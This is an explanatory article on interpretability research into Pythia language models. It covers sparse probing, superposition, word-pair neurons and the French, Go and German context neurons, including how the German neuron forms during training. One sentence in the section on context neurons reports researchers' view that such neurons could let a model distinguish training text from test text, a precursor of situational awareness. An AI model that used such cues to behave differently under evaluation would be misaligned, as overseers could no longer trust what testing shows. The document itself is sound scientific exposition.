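# Context neurons in language models, such as the French neuron found by sparse probing

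## Neurons, features and k-sparse probing

A context neuron is a unit in a language model that is active across text of one kind, such as French prose or Go source code, and mostly inactive elsewhere. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described a group of them in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models. They found these neurons by sparse probing, which involves training classifiers that can use only a handful of neurons and checking how well each classifier recognises a feature such as French text. The same method led them to neurons in the early layers that each respond to many unrelated word pairs. Researchers use the field's terms loosely, so the definitions come first.

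### What a neuron computes

Pythia models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. At each position in the text it maintains a vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each position on its own. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Leaving attention aside, the MLP in layer $\ell$ changes the stream $h$ as follows:

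$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\gamma$ normalises the vector, the $W$'s and $b$'s are learned weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In Pythia, $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

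A neuron is one element of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$. Neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$. The dot product measures how strongly the stream points in the direction $w_i$, the bias shifts the threshold, and the GELU flattens most of what falls below it. The activation then multiplies the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the result goes into the stream. So each neuron has one input direction and one output direction.

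Some authors also call the entries of the residual stream neurons. Gurnee and colleagues do not, because no single coordinate there has to mean anything. If one rotated the coordinate system of the residual stream and rotated the surrounding matrices to match, the model should still work as before. This fails just after the nonlinearity, because the GELU acts on each coordinate separately. Such a coordinate system is called a privileged basis, and it makes individual neurons worth inspecting. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters in the newer model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour, on a test of subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output.

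### Features, and how neurons carry them

A feature here is a property of the input that a person would recognise, such as the text being in French or a token being a verb. Usage has since shifted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure in the model's activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour. The older definition doesn't require a causal effect, so a neuron can track a feature perfectly without affecting the model's behaviour.

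A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. The distinction depends on what counts as unrelated, and nobody has a formal test for that. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons arguably has one feature, cutlery, while a neuron that activates for dice and poetry has two.

A representation is distributed when a feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, which may be two to five neurons or a large share of the layer. A layer exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Studying a single neuron can be enough to show that it is polysemantic, but showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than the layer has neurons.

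A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so by the pigeonhole principle some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A layer might have as many features as neurons, with every feature lying at an angle to the neuron axes, and each neuron would then respond to several features. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition also does not require distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text almost never mix, so later layers could use context to determine which meaning applies.

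### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) uses small ReLU networks and synthetic data to study whether a model can store more features than it has dimensions and recover them intact. Gurnee and colleagues give an idealised case that readers can check by hand.

Take $n$ features of which exactly one is present at a time. Assign each feature a vector in the plane, with the vectors evenly spaced around a circle of radius $\alpha$:

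$$w_i = \alpha\,\big(\cos(2\pi i/n),\ \sin(2\pi i/n)\big)$$

When feature $i$ is present, the model stores $w_i$, which is just two numbers. To read feature $j$ back, it takes the dot product with $w_j$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha^2\cos(2\pi(i-j)/n) + b\big)$$

This should come out as 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all others. For the right feature the angle is zero, so $\alpha^2 + b = 1$. The most troublesome wrong features are the two neighbours on the circle. Setting their value to exactly zero before the ReLU gives $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$. Subtract the second equation from the first and the bias drops out:

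$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$$

For $n = 5$ the cosine is 0.309, so the squared norm $\alpha^2$ is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. The output for the correct feature is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and for its nearest neighbours it is 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. For the two features further round the circle, the value is −1.618, which the ReLU sets to 0. Each of the five features can therefore be recovered from two dimensions without error.

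With $n = 100$ the recipe still works, but the squared norm is about 507 and the bias about −506. The right feature returns 1 and its neighbour 0, but each output is now a small difference between two large numbers. For large $n$ the squared norm grows roughly as $n^2/20$.

The construction works only when the features occur one at a time. Suppose that, with $n = 5$, features 1 and 3 are present together and the model stores the sum of their vectors. The value for feature 1 is then 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU returns 0, and the same happens for feature 3. Feature 2, which is absent, gets a value of 0.447. This cross-talk is called interference. Word pairs avoid this form of it because only one pair can end at any given token. A property like "this text is French" occurs alongside many other properties, which is one reason to suspect that models store it differently.

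The circle is a model of storage, and it uses as many ReLUs as there are features. It does not show how a layer could compute with fewer neurons than features, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They take from it a hint about what to look for in real weights, namely large input norms together with negative biases, and they use the product of the two as a rough indicator. (The formula in their appendix for that product is in fact the bias alone. The actual product, $\alpha b$, is about −0.54 for five features and −11,400 for a hundred, so the trend they rely on survives.)

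If features do share neurons, one response is to stop using neurons as the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which few entries are active, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. In the standard form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$:

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

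The entries of $z$ are candidate features that aren't named in advance, so researchers have to work out what they mean afterwards. These autoencoders became a dominant tool after 2023, but the case for abandoning neurons has since weakened. In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons for a near-complete circuit, making it as small as a circuit built from autoencoder features.

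### The k-sparse probe

Probing starts from the other end, with a feature that the researcher has already named. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the feature from a model's internal activations. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, so its prediction depends on

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i a_i, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of neurons. With $k = 1$ this amounts to a threshold on one neuron. If such a probe separates French from everything else, the researcher has a specific neuron to examine.

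Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to seven Pythia models. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons in 6 layers, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers. All seven were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, in the same order. EleutherAI has since updated the suite, so the neuron numbers in the study refer to the original versions. The team probed for over 100 features in ten categories, including the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, the part of the Pile a document came from, parts of speech, 21 compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

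To probe for the language of a text, the team used 28,084 labelled 512-token sequences of parliamentary text in nine languages, with one yes-or-no task per language. They ran the text through the model and recorded the neuron activations in every layer. For a feature of a single token, such as "verb", the probe uses the activations at that token. Language is a feature of a whole passage, so they averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence. They then chose $k$ neurons, fitted a logistic regression on those neurons alone, and tested it on held-out text.

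A neuron that activates only on French nouns also has a higher average activation on French text, so a probe trained on averaged activations cannot distinguish it from a neuron for French in general. Telling the two apart requires checking their activations on individual tokens after probing.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. When probing for "this person is a politician", a neuron for political content in general will score well if the dataset contains only names of people, and a neuron for people will score well if the negative examples are random tokens. The parliamentary text has a similar problem because its speeches are alike in style and subject, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe could be detecting style or topic.

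### Choosing the neurons

Finding the best $k$ neurons is a hard combinatorial problem. One layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 2.1 million pairs and more than $10^{21}$ sets of eight. The study compared several methods that avoid testing every set.

Mean difference is the simplest way to choose neurons for a $k$-sparse probe. It subtracts each neuron's average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. It scores neurons one at a time, so it can pick several that carry the same information.

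Adaptive thresholding first trains a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients and retrains the probe on those. This suits a sweep over many values of $k$, and the team used it to go from 256 neurons down to 1.

Optimal sparse probing treats neuron selection as an exact optimisation problem and searches for a set of $k$ neurons that is provably the best on the training data. To keep the search feasible, the team restricted it to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger $k$. The guarantee therefore covers only those 50 neurons, and only searches that finished in time.

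| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Largest coefficients of an L1-regularised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, defined below) are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each. The published comparison has no figures for adaptive thresholding. For a single neuron, the crude method scores as well as the optimal one in a fraction of the time. The more elaborate methods score slightly higher at $k = 8$, because it helps to choose neurons that complement each other.

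In the first row of the table, eight random neurons reach 0.755, so a respectable score does not necessarily mean that anyone has found the right neurons. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for grammaticality. Probes work well on small random subsets of a model's hidden units, although selected units do better, and the difference grows as the subsets get smaller.

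In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations. On 113 classification tasks, they compared probes on autoencoder units, selected by mean difference, with ordinary probes on the full activation vector. They found no consistent gain from using the autoencoder units, even with scarce data or noisy labels.

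### What a score can and cannot show

Precision is the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct. Recall is the share of true positives that it catches. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision and recall are often more informative separately than combined in a single score. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron tracks something narrower than the label. Another neuron in the same model activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives, so neither neuron matches a standard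 grammatical category.

When a probe does poorly with one neuron but well with several, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a compound of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe using all three neurons would then succeed where a one-neuron probe failed, even without superposition. Other features need far more neurons than a sparse probe uses. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90%.

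A high probing score can mislead if the test set has too few negative examples that also activate the neuron. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but by raw count, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare among random tokens to lower the score much. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a more extreme case when they probed neurons in newer models for 1,500 two-word phrases. The mean AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.988, but the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases.

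A probe measures only the correlation between a neuron's activation and a feature, so it cannot show whether the model uses the neuron. The activations may contain information that no later computation depends on. The usual test is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at a constant and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. The constant can be zero or the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

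Gurnee and colleagues ablated individual neurons that predicted whether a named person was male or female, what the person did for a living, and whether the person was alive. They tested the models with prompts that asked them to classify people on these points from a few examples. The ablations had very little effect on the answers. The model may have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to it, or other neurons may carry the same information, so that losing one hardly matters. Ablating neurons one at a time cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

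## Neurons shared by many word pairs, and neurons dedicated to French or Go code

Language models process text as tokens, which often split a single unit of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, and "Harvard" becomes "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. The model has to combine such tokens, and researchers suspected before the Pythia study that this happens in the early layers. There are far more useful combinations of tokens than neurons in a layer, so these layers are a natural place to look for superposition.

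### Twenty-one word pairs

Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in the Pile's test set. They kept only pairs in which neither word strongly predicts the other, then chose 21 by hand whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "prime factors" and "living room". For each pair XY, they collected up to 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens ending in XY. The negative examples were up to 4,000 snippets ending in X followed by a different word, and up to 4,000 ending in Y preceded by a different word. The probe reads the neurons at the last token. A neuron that responds to "security" regardless of the word before it does badly on this test, because it also activates on "national security".

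From layer 1 onward, many single neurons separated their word pair from the negative examples almost perfectly. (Layer 0 can't do this in Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel and the first MLP receives only the current token.) On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated sequences. For example, 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, activates on "factors" after "prime", on "Coven" after "International", and on much else. But 16 of its top 20 activations in 10 billion tokens of training text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron specialized in such words.

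Several neurons like this can together detect a word pair well, even if each is a poor detector on its own. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that each activate more on "social security" than on either word paired with a different one. Each also activates on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

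An idealised case shows why adding the activations of three neurons can identify a word pair. If each neuron responds to a random 1% of a million word pairs, then 10,000 pairs activate any one neuron, about 100 activate a given two, and only about one activates all three. The right pair produces three activations, while almost every other pair produces at most two. Real neurons respond with varying strength, so the gap is less clear, but the sum can still identify the pair even though each neuron responds to many others.

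### Is this superposition?

A probe can also succeed with several neurons because the feature is a composite. Here, one neuron would detect "the previous word is social" and another "this word is security". Neel Nanda, who supervised the study, discussed this problem in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. A probe that may use every neuron can detect any pair in this way, even nonsense like "social lap", because the model represents both tokens anyway. This explanation does not fit the three "social security" neurons, since each one already responds more strongly to the full pair. They also activate on the same input, whereas neurons for separate subtypes of a feature would not. When the team probed for athletes, for example, they found separate neurons for different sports, and only one of them activates for a given athlete. Nanda said they probably should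 have shown that familiar word combinations are easier to detect than random ones, but the paper does not include that test.

More recently, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) objected in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that some apparent polysemanticity comes from shared words. A neuron that activates for both a financial bank and a river bank, for example, may just be responding to the word "bank". In nine models, three of them from the Pythia family, sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more similar neuron activations than sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. Correcting for this reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, which they consider a lower bound. The objection barely applies to N111, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common.

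Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the features simply lie at an angle to the neuron axes. They multiplied the activations from layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B by a random matrix, which mixes all the neurons into new directions. They then trained single-variable probes on both the original and the multiplied activations and compared the 50 best of each. Individual neurons predicted the word pairs better than random directions did. Usually one to five neurons stood out, and many others still scored well. The neuron axes are therefore meaningful for word pairs, and a rotation alone doesn't explain why single neurons respond to many of them.

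Superposition also requires more features than neurons, which 21 word pairs cannot establish for a layer of 8,192 neurons. The team instead argues that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons but can probably respond appropriately to the names of more people than that, and that most of these names span several tokens. I find this hard to dispute for whole models, but it doesn't show how many features any single layer has.

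Gurnee and colleagues also checked the weights in every layer of all seven models for the large input norms and negative biases that the circle construction had suggested. The early layers stood out sharply, so the team inferred that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. The inference is loose, since the circle is a model of storage and not of neurons sharing features. The team calls the pattern suggestive and acknowledges that something else could produce it, and that other forms of superposition might leave no such trace.

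Later evidence supports the claim that early layers join tokens more strongly than the claim about how they do it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how twelve language models process words split into two to six tokens. In layer 1, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last token, and the MLP combines the signal with that last token. Most of the joining happens in the first 6–30% of layers. These results match the division of labour the Pythia study proposed, but they don't show that the neurons involved are shared.

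### What small neuron circuits imply

Arora and colleagues found that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in autoencoder units, both in Llama and in two Gemma 2 models. This counts against dense superposition, in which each feature is spread across a large share of a layer's neurons, though not necessarily against superposition in general. If features were spread that widely, one might expect a neuron circuit to need many more parts.

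A small circuit does not show that each of its neurons carries one feature. Three neurons are enough to detect "social security", so a circuit that used them would be small even though all three respond to many other things. A circuit is also specific to a task. The agreement test uses short sentences built from four templates, which rarely contain the other things a neuron responds to. Some neurons in these circuits clearly respond to more than one feature. One activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

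A single neuron can still have a large effect on a model's answer. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing a given city, and found a neuron that activates on "is" when the text is about state capitals. By rescaling this neuron, they switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples. But neurons with a short description are the exception, at least in older models. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203.

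### Why French might get a neuron of its own

Although sharing neurons works well, Gurnee and colleagues guessed that models would dedicate neurons to features of a whole passage, such as "this is French". Their argument has three premises.

The first concerns which features occur together. When two features share a neuron and only one is present, the model has to work out which one it is. This is alternating interference. When both are present, it has to register both without mistaking them for a double dose of one. This is simultaneous interference, and it is much harder to clean up with a GELU. If two independent features each occur at a token with probability $p$, then

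$$P(\text{exactly one}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{both}) = p^2$$

If two independent features each occur with probability $p = 0.001$, exactly one of them is present on about one token in 500, and both are present on one in a million. Rare features can therefore share neurons with little interference, and word pairs with even less, because two different pairs never coincide. French occurs together with verbs, dates, place names and almost any topic, so sharing neurons with those features would cause more interference.

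The second premise is that word pairs have sharper boundaries than contexts such as French. A neuron that detects "social security" responds to two facts, that the previous token was "social" and that the current one is "security". It activates much more strongly when both are true than when only one is. Whether a text is French may depend on many small clues, and the model may in effect represent a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A graded signal is harder to store in a shared neuron, because weak evidence of French can produce the same activation as strong evidence of another feature.

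The third premise is that context features are more important than word-pair features. Knowing that a text is French improves the prediction of nearly every token in it, while recognising "prime factors" helps in a few places. In toy models with graded features of very unequal importance, the most important features each have their own dimension.

Contexts also exclude each other, which weakens the first premise. By the reasoning behind the example of neurons shared by Python code and romance novels, French and Go code should be ideal candidates for sharing a neuron. But that example requires later layers to already have information about which kind of text they are processing. They couldn't use that information to interpret a neuron shared between "this is French" and "this is Go", because the neuron is supposed to provide it. The example therefore shows how features *within* a context could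 share neurons, assuming the context itself is already clearly represented.

That clean form could also come from several shared neurons that add up to "French", as they do to "social security". Only the second premise makes this less likely. Gurnee and colleagues also concede that an important feature might share its neuron with rare features that seldom occur alongside it. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a neuron dedicated mostly to French, perhaps shared with a few rare features.

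### The French, Go and patent neurons

The probes for natural language, programming language and document source all found neurons that activate in one context and hardly anywhere else. The team then recorded these neurons' activations on every token, which addresses the concern that a supposed French neuron responds only to French nouns.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token across contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 1B.L6.N3108, in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, activates on it only in Go code. The token alone doesn't identify the language, so the neuron provides the missing information. The researchers think this kind of disambiguation is one role of context neurons. A similar neuron activates on documents from the US Patent Office. Since these are in English, it presumably responds to their vocabulary and phrasing. The researchers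 note that a model could use neurons like this to distinguish training text from test text, and they regard them as a minimal precursor of situational awareness.

Ablation gives the strongest evidence that the model uses these neurons. The team fixed one neuron at zero on every token and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. In the 70M model, ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and generally barely changed it in other contexts. The neurons for people's gender and occupation showed no comparable effect. Some of the 8% may be an artefact of fixing the neuron at zero instead of at its average value, but an increase largely confined to one context is hard to explain unless later computation uses the neuron.

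In the 6.9B model, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure is for French, and the context neurons it shows from that model are for document sources, so this figure and the one for the smaller model may not describe the same kind of text. Still, they suggest that a single neuron matters much less in a larger model.

### What changes with model size

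The 6.9B model has 43 times as many neurons as the 70M model. A larger model could dedicate the extra neurons to features that the smaller model represents poorly or not at all, or it could replace one broad neuron with several narrower ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online.

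A newly dedicated neuron improves a one-neuron probe, but splitting makes the probe worse because no single neuron covers the whole feature any more. The team found both trends when it reduced its probes from 256 neurons to one. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound words changed little, and for some of the simplest features, the smallest models had sparser representations than larger ones.

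Either splitting or several neurons carrying the same information could explain the small effect in the 6.9B model. The study did not distinguish between these explanations. It suggests checking whether a few narrow neurons in the larger model add up to the broad one in the smaller model, but leaves this to future work.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, approached the question of size without choosing features in advance. They ran the same 10 million tokens through models from different families, including Pythia, and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match in activation. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons $N$:

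$$|R| = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5\text{–}0.7$$

A model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many matched ones, so their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. In larger models, the matched neurons are also more selective and shift towards subjects like code and mathematics, while the rest remain polysemantic. Untrained networks show no such growth. These results fit the importance premise, since features that matter to every model would be the first to get their own neurons. Dravid and colleagues explain their results with a similar model, but it assumes superposition, so it isn't independent evidence that superposition occurs.

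### How far "monosemantic" holds

Gurnee and colleagues describe the context neurons as seemingly monosemantic but say that this is extremely difficult to prove. I think the evidence shows only that the neurons are selective for a context.

The French neuron also activates in non-French text, on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. These activations are errors if the neuron's label is "this text is French", but correct if the label is a broader one like "associated with French or France", which still describes a single feature. As with the cutlery neuron, no formal test decides between the two labels. However, almost any neuron can appear to represent one feature if its label is broad enough, so a broader label should predict new cases as well as cover the known ones.

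Many code neurons do not activate inside comments. The labels came from software that classified whole files, so a comment in a Go file is labeled as Go even when it is an English sentence. Separating such comments from code is arguably more sensible, so the mismatch reflects a limitation of the labels more than a fault in the neurons.

Rare inputs are the most serious difficulty. If the French neuron also responded to a sequence that occurs once in a hundred million tokens, neither the averages nor a random sample would be likely to reveal it. Results can depend heavily on the sample, as they did for N111. The team's published description of that neuron came from 300 million tokens, but the German words dominated its top examples in a run on 10 billion. For the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations in text expected to contain little French. This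 method can find counterexamples but can't show that there are none.

The text in all nine languages comes from the same kind of parliamentary proceedings, so formal style alone cannot separate French from German or Greek, although a difference in topics could. A neuron for French parliamentary speech would pass the probing test just as well as one for French in general. The neuron's activations on French names in other text are evidence against this narrower reading, but testing it directly would require data that includes French recipes, novels and chat messages.

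## What the German neuron does and how it forms during training

Ablation had shown that Pythia's predictions depend on context neurons, but not how the model uses them. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied how the model uses a neuron that detects German and how that neuron changes during training. The neuron, L3N669, is neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter model. The study did not follow the French neuron, which may have developed differently.

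### Finding the neuron and ablating it

The team worked with German and English text from the European Parliament. For every neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activations on each language, fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. L3N669 separated the languages best, with an F1 of 0.97. A probe that always predicts German would get 0.67 on this balanced data.

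All the negative examples were English, so a neuron that activates on every foreign language would also pass the test. L3N669's effect on the model's output suggests it is more specific, but the team had no such evidence for most of the other neurons it found.

The ablation of L3N669 fixed its activation at its average on English text. This average need not be zero, and later layers may rely on it as a constant, like a bias. Setting the neuron to zero would remove that constant along with the information about language. Using the English average instead keeps the neuron in its usual state for English while the model processes German text. In the fully trained model, this ablation raised the loss on German text by over 10%. The 8% increase for the French neuron came from setting it to zero, so the two figures can't be compared to judge which neuron matters more.

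### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect the output in two ways. It adds to the residual stream, which the model's final step converts into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, and the change this addition makes to the logits by itself is the neuron's direct effect. Layers 4 and 5 also read the stream, and the changes the neuron causes in what they compute are its indirect effect.

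Let $a$ be the neuron's normal activation, $\bar a$ its average on English, and $m(a)$ the outputs of all later layers when the neuron has activation $a$. If $L$ is the loss, then

$$\text{direct} = L(\bar a,\, m(a)) - L(a,\, m(a))$$

$$\text{indirect} = L(a,\, m(\bar a)) - L(a,\, m(a))$$

The mixed terms never occur in an ordinary run, so Quirke and colleagues created them by patching, which means replacing a component's output with one saved from another run. For the direct effect, they saved the later layers' outputs from a normal run and inserted them into a run with the neuron ablated, so that the ablation did not change those outputs. For the indirect effect, they saved the later layers' outputs from an ablated run and inserted them into a run with the neuron working normally.

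The two effects need not add up to the total, because loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the correct one leads by 3 units. The neuron adds 1 unit to this lead directly and 3 through later layers. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$, so removing the direct part raises it by 0.08 and removing the indirect part raises it by 0.64. Removing both puts the correct token 1 unit behind and raises the loss by 1.26, which is more than the sum of the separate increases, 0.72.

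On ordinary German text, both effects of L3N669 were large.

### Raising common German words

The team measured the neuron's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its output vector by the matrix that produces them. This gives the amount by which each unit of activation raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of text.

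On average, L3N669 strongly raised the logits of common German tokens and had almost no effect on those of common English tokens. The comparison used the 200 most frequent tokens in each language, minus numbers, punctuation and tokens common in both, which left 188 per language. Common German words are more likely in German text whatever the sentence is about, and a single neuron can raise their probability without relying on later layers.

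### Continuing German trigrams

The indirect effect is harder to describe because it can involve anything the later layers compute. Quirke and colleagues studied one part of it, which they call contextual n-grams. These are short token sequences that the model continues correctly only with the German neuron intact. They collected 189 three-token sequences whose last token the model normally predicted well but predicted badly after ablation, and for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

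They also checked that the trigrams work outside their original sentences. Each test prompt consisted of 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, followed by the trigram. Grammar and meaning can't help much in such a prompt, so the model has little to rely on besides the trigram and the text looking German.

The paper prints no individual trigram, but an invented one, "im Namen der" ("in the name of the"), can show the mechanism if each word is treated as one token. The prompt ends with "im Namen", and the model should predict "der". The German tokens earlier in the prompt activate L3N669, which adds its output to the residual stream at "Namen". The stream at that position also encodes that the previous word was "im", so a neuron in layer 4 or 5 can combine this information with the German neuron's output.

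Suppose this later neuron receives 2 units of input from "im Namen" and 1.5 from L3N669, and has a bias of −2.5. The sum is 1, so the neuron activates and raises the logit of "der". With L3N669 ablated, the sum is −0.5, which the GELU turns into a value near zero, so the neuron no longer raises that logit. German text without "im Namen" doesn't activate the neuron either. In the real model, several later neurons presumably contribute, since Quirke and colleagues note that contextual n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons.

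In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. The team selected them because they depend on the neuron, so the increase doesn't show how many German trigrams do. The filter also guaranteed that the indirect effect on these trigrams would be larger than the direct effect. The large indirect effect on ordinary German text is better evidence that later layers use the neuron, although contextual n-grams may account for only part of that effect.

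### The order in which the parts appear

Pythia suits this kind of study because EleutherAI saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 154 of them: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers without the corresponding steps. If the untrained model is checkpoint 0, their results fall as follows.

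| Checkpoint | Training step | Tokens processed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | German trigrams and many German-detecting neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

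If the numbering starts at 1 instead, checkpoint 10 is step 256 and the step numbers in the later rows are 1,000 lower. Either way, the model could continue the trigrams within the first 0.5% of training.

Before checkpoint 30, the model predicted the trigrams without relying on the German neuron, L3N669. Ablating the neuron had a negligible effect on the trigrams, even though it already separated German from English well. The model came to depend on the neuron more over the rest of training, while the trigram loss barely improved. A high probing score at checkpoint 13 would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the model used the neuron at that time.

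Some of this growth could come from how the team chose its trigrams. If a neuron matters greatly for the chosen sequences at the end of training, it will tend to matter less for them earlier. The rise from 0.4% to over 10% on German text in general is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on selected trigrams, although the neuron itself stood out partly for its importance at the end of training.

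### The German neurons that did not last

At some point in training, 229 neurons, nearly 2% of all neurons in the model, reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Most of them got there around checkpoint 10. Their scores then fell steeply by checkpoint 15 (step 5,000), while L3N669 kept improving.

Ablating most of these neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss in German or English. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model forms so many detectors that it hardly uses. They point to a similar pattern in image classifiers, where neurons selective for one class of image form early and later disappear. In those models, however, ablation showed that the neurons' importance also rose and then fell.

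The team ablated these neurons one at a time, so the small effects could again mean that several neurons carried the same information. Ablating the whole group at checkpoint 10 would show whether the early model made little use of that information.

### Second-order circuits and sudden steps

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, a mechanism built from parts that had already formed for other uses. German detection and the trigrams each helped prediction separately before the model connected them. An earlier abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* called it a "hierarchical feature" and said that the neuron itself also formed gradually. The F1 scores partly fit both descriptions, since most of the increase came early but they kept improving until checkpoint 30.

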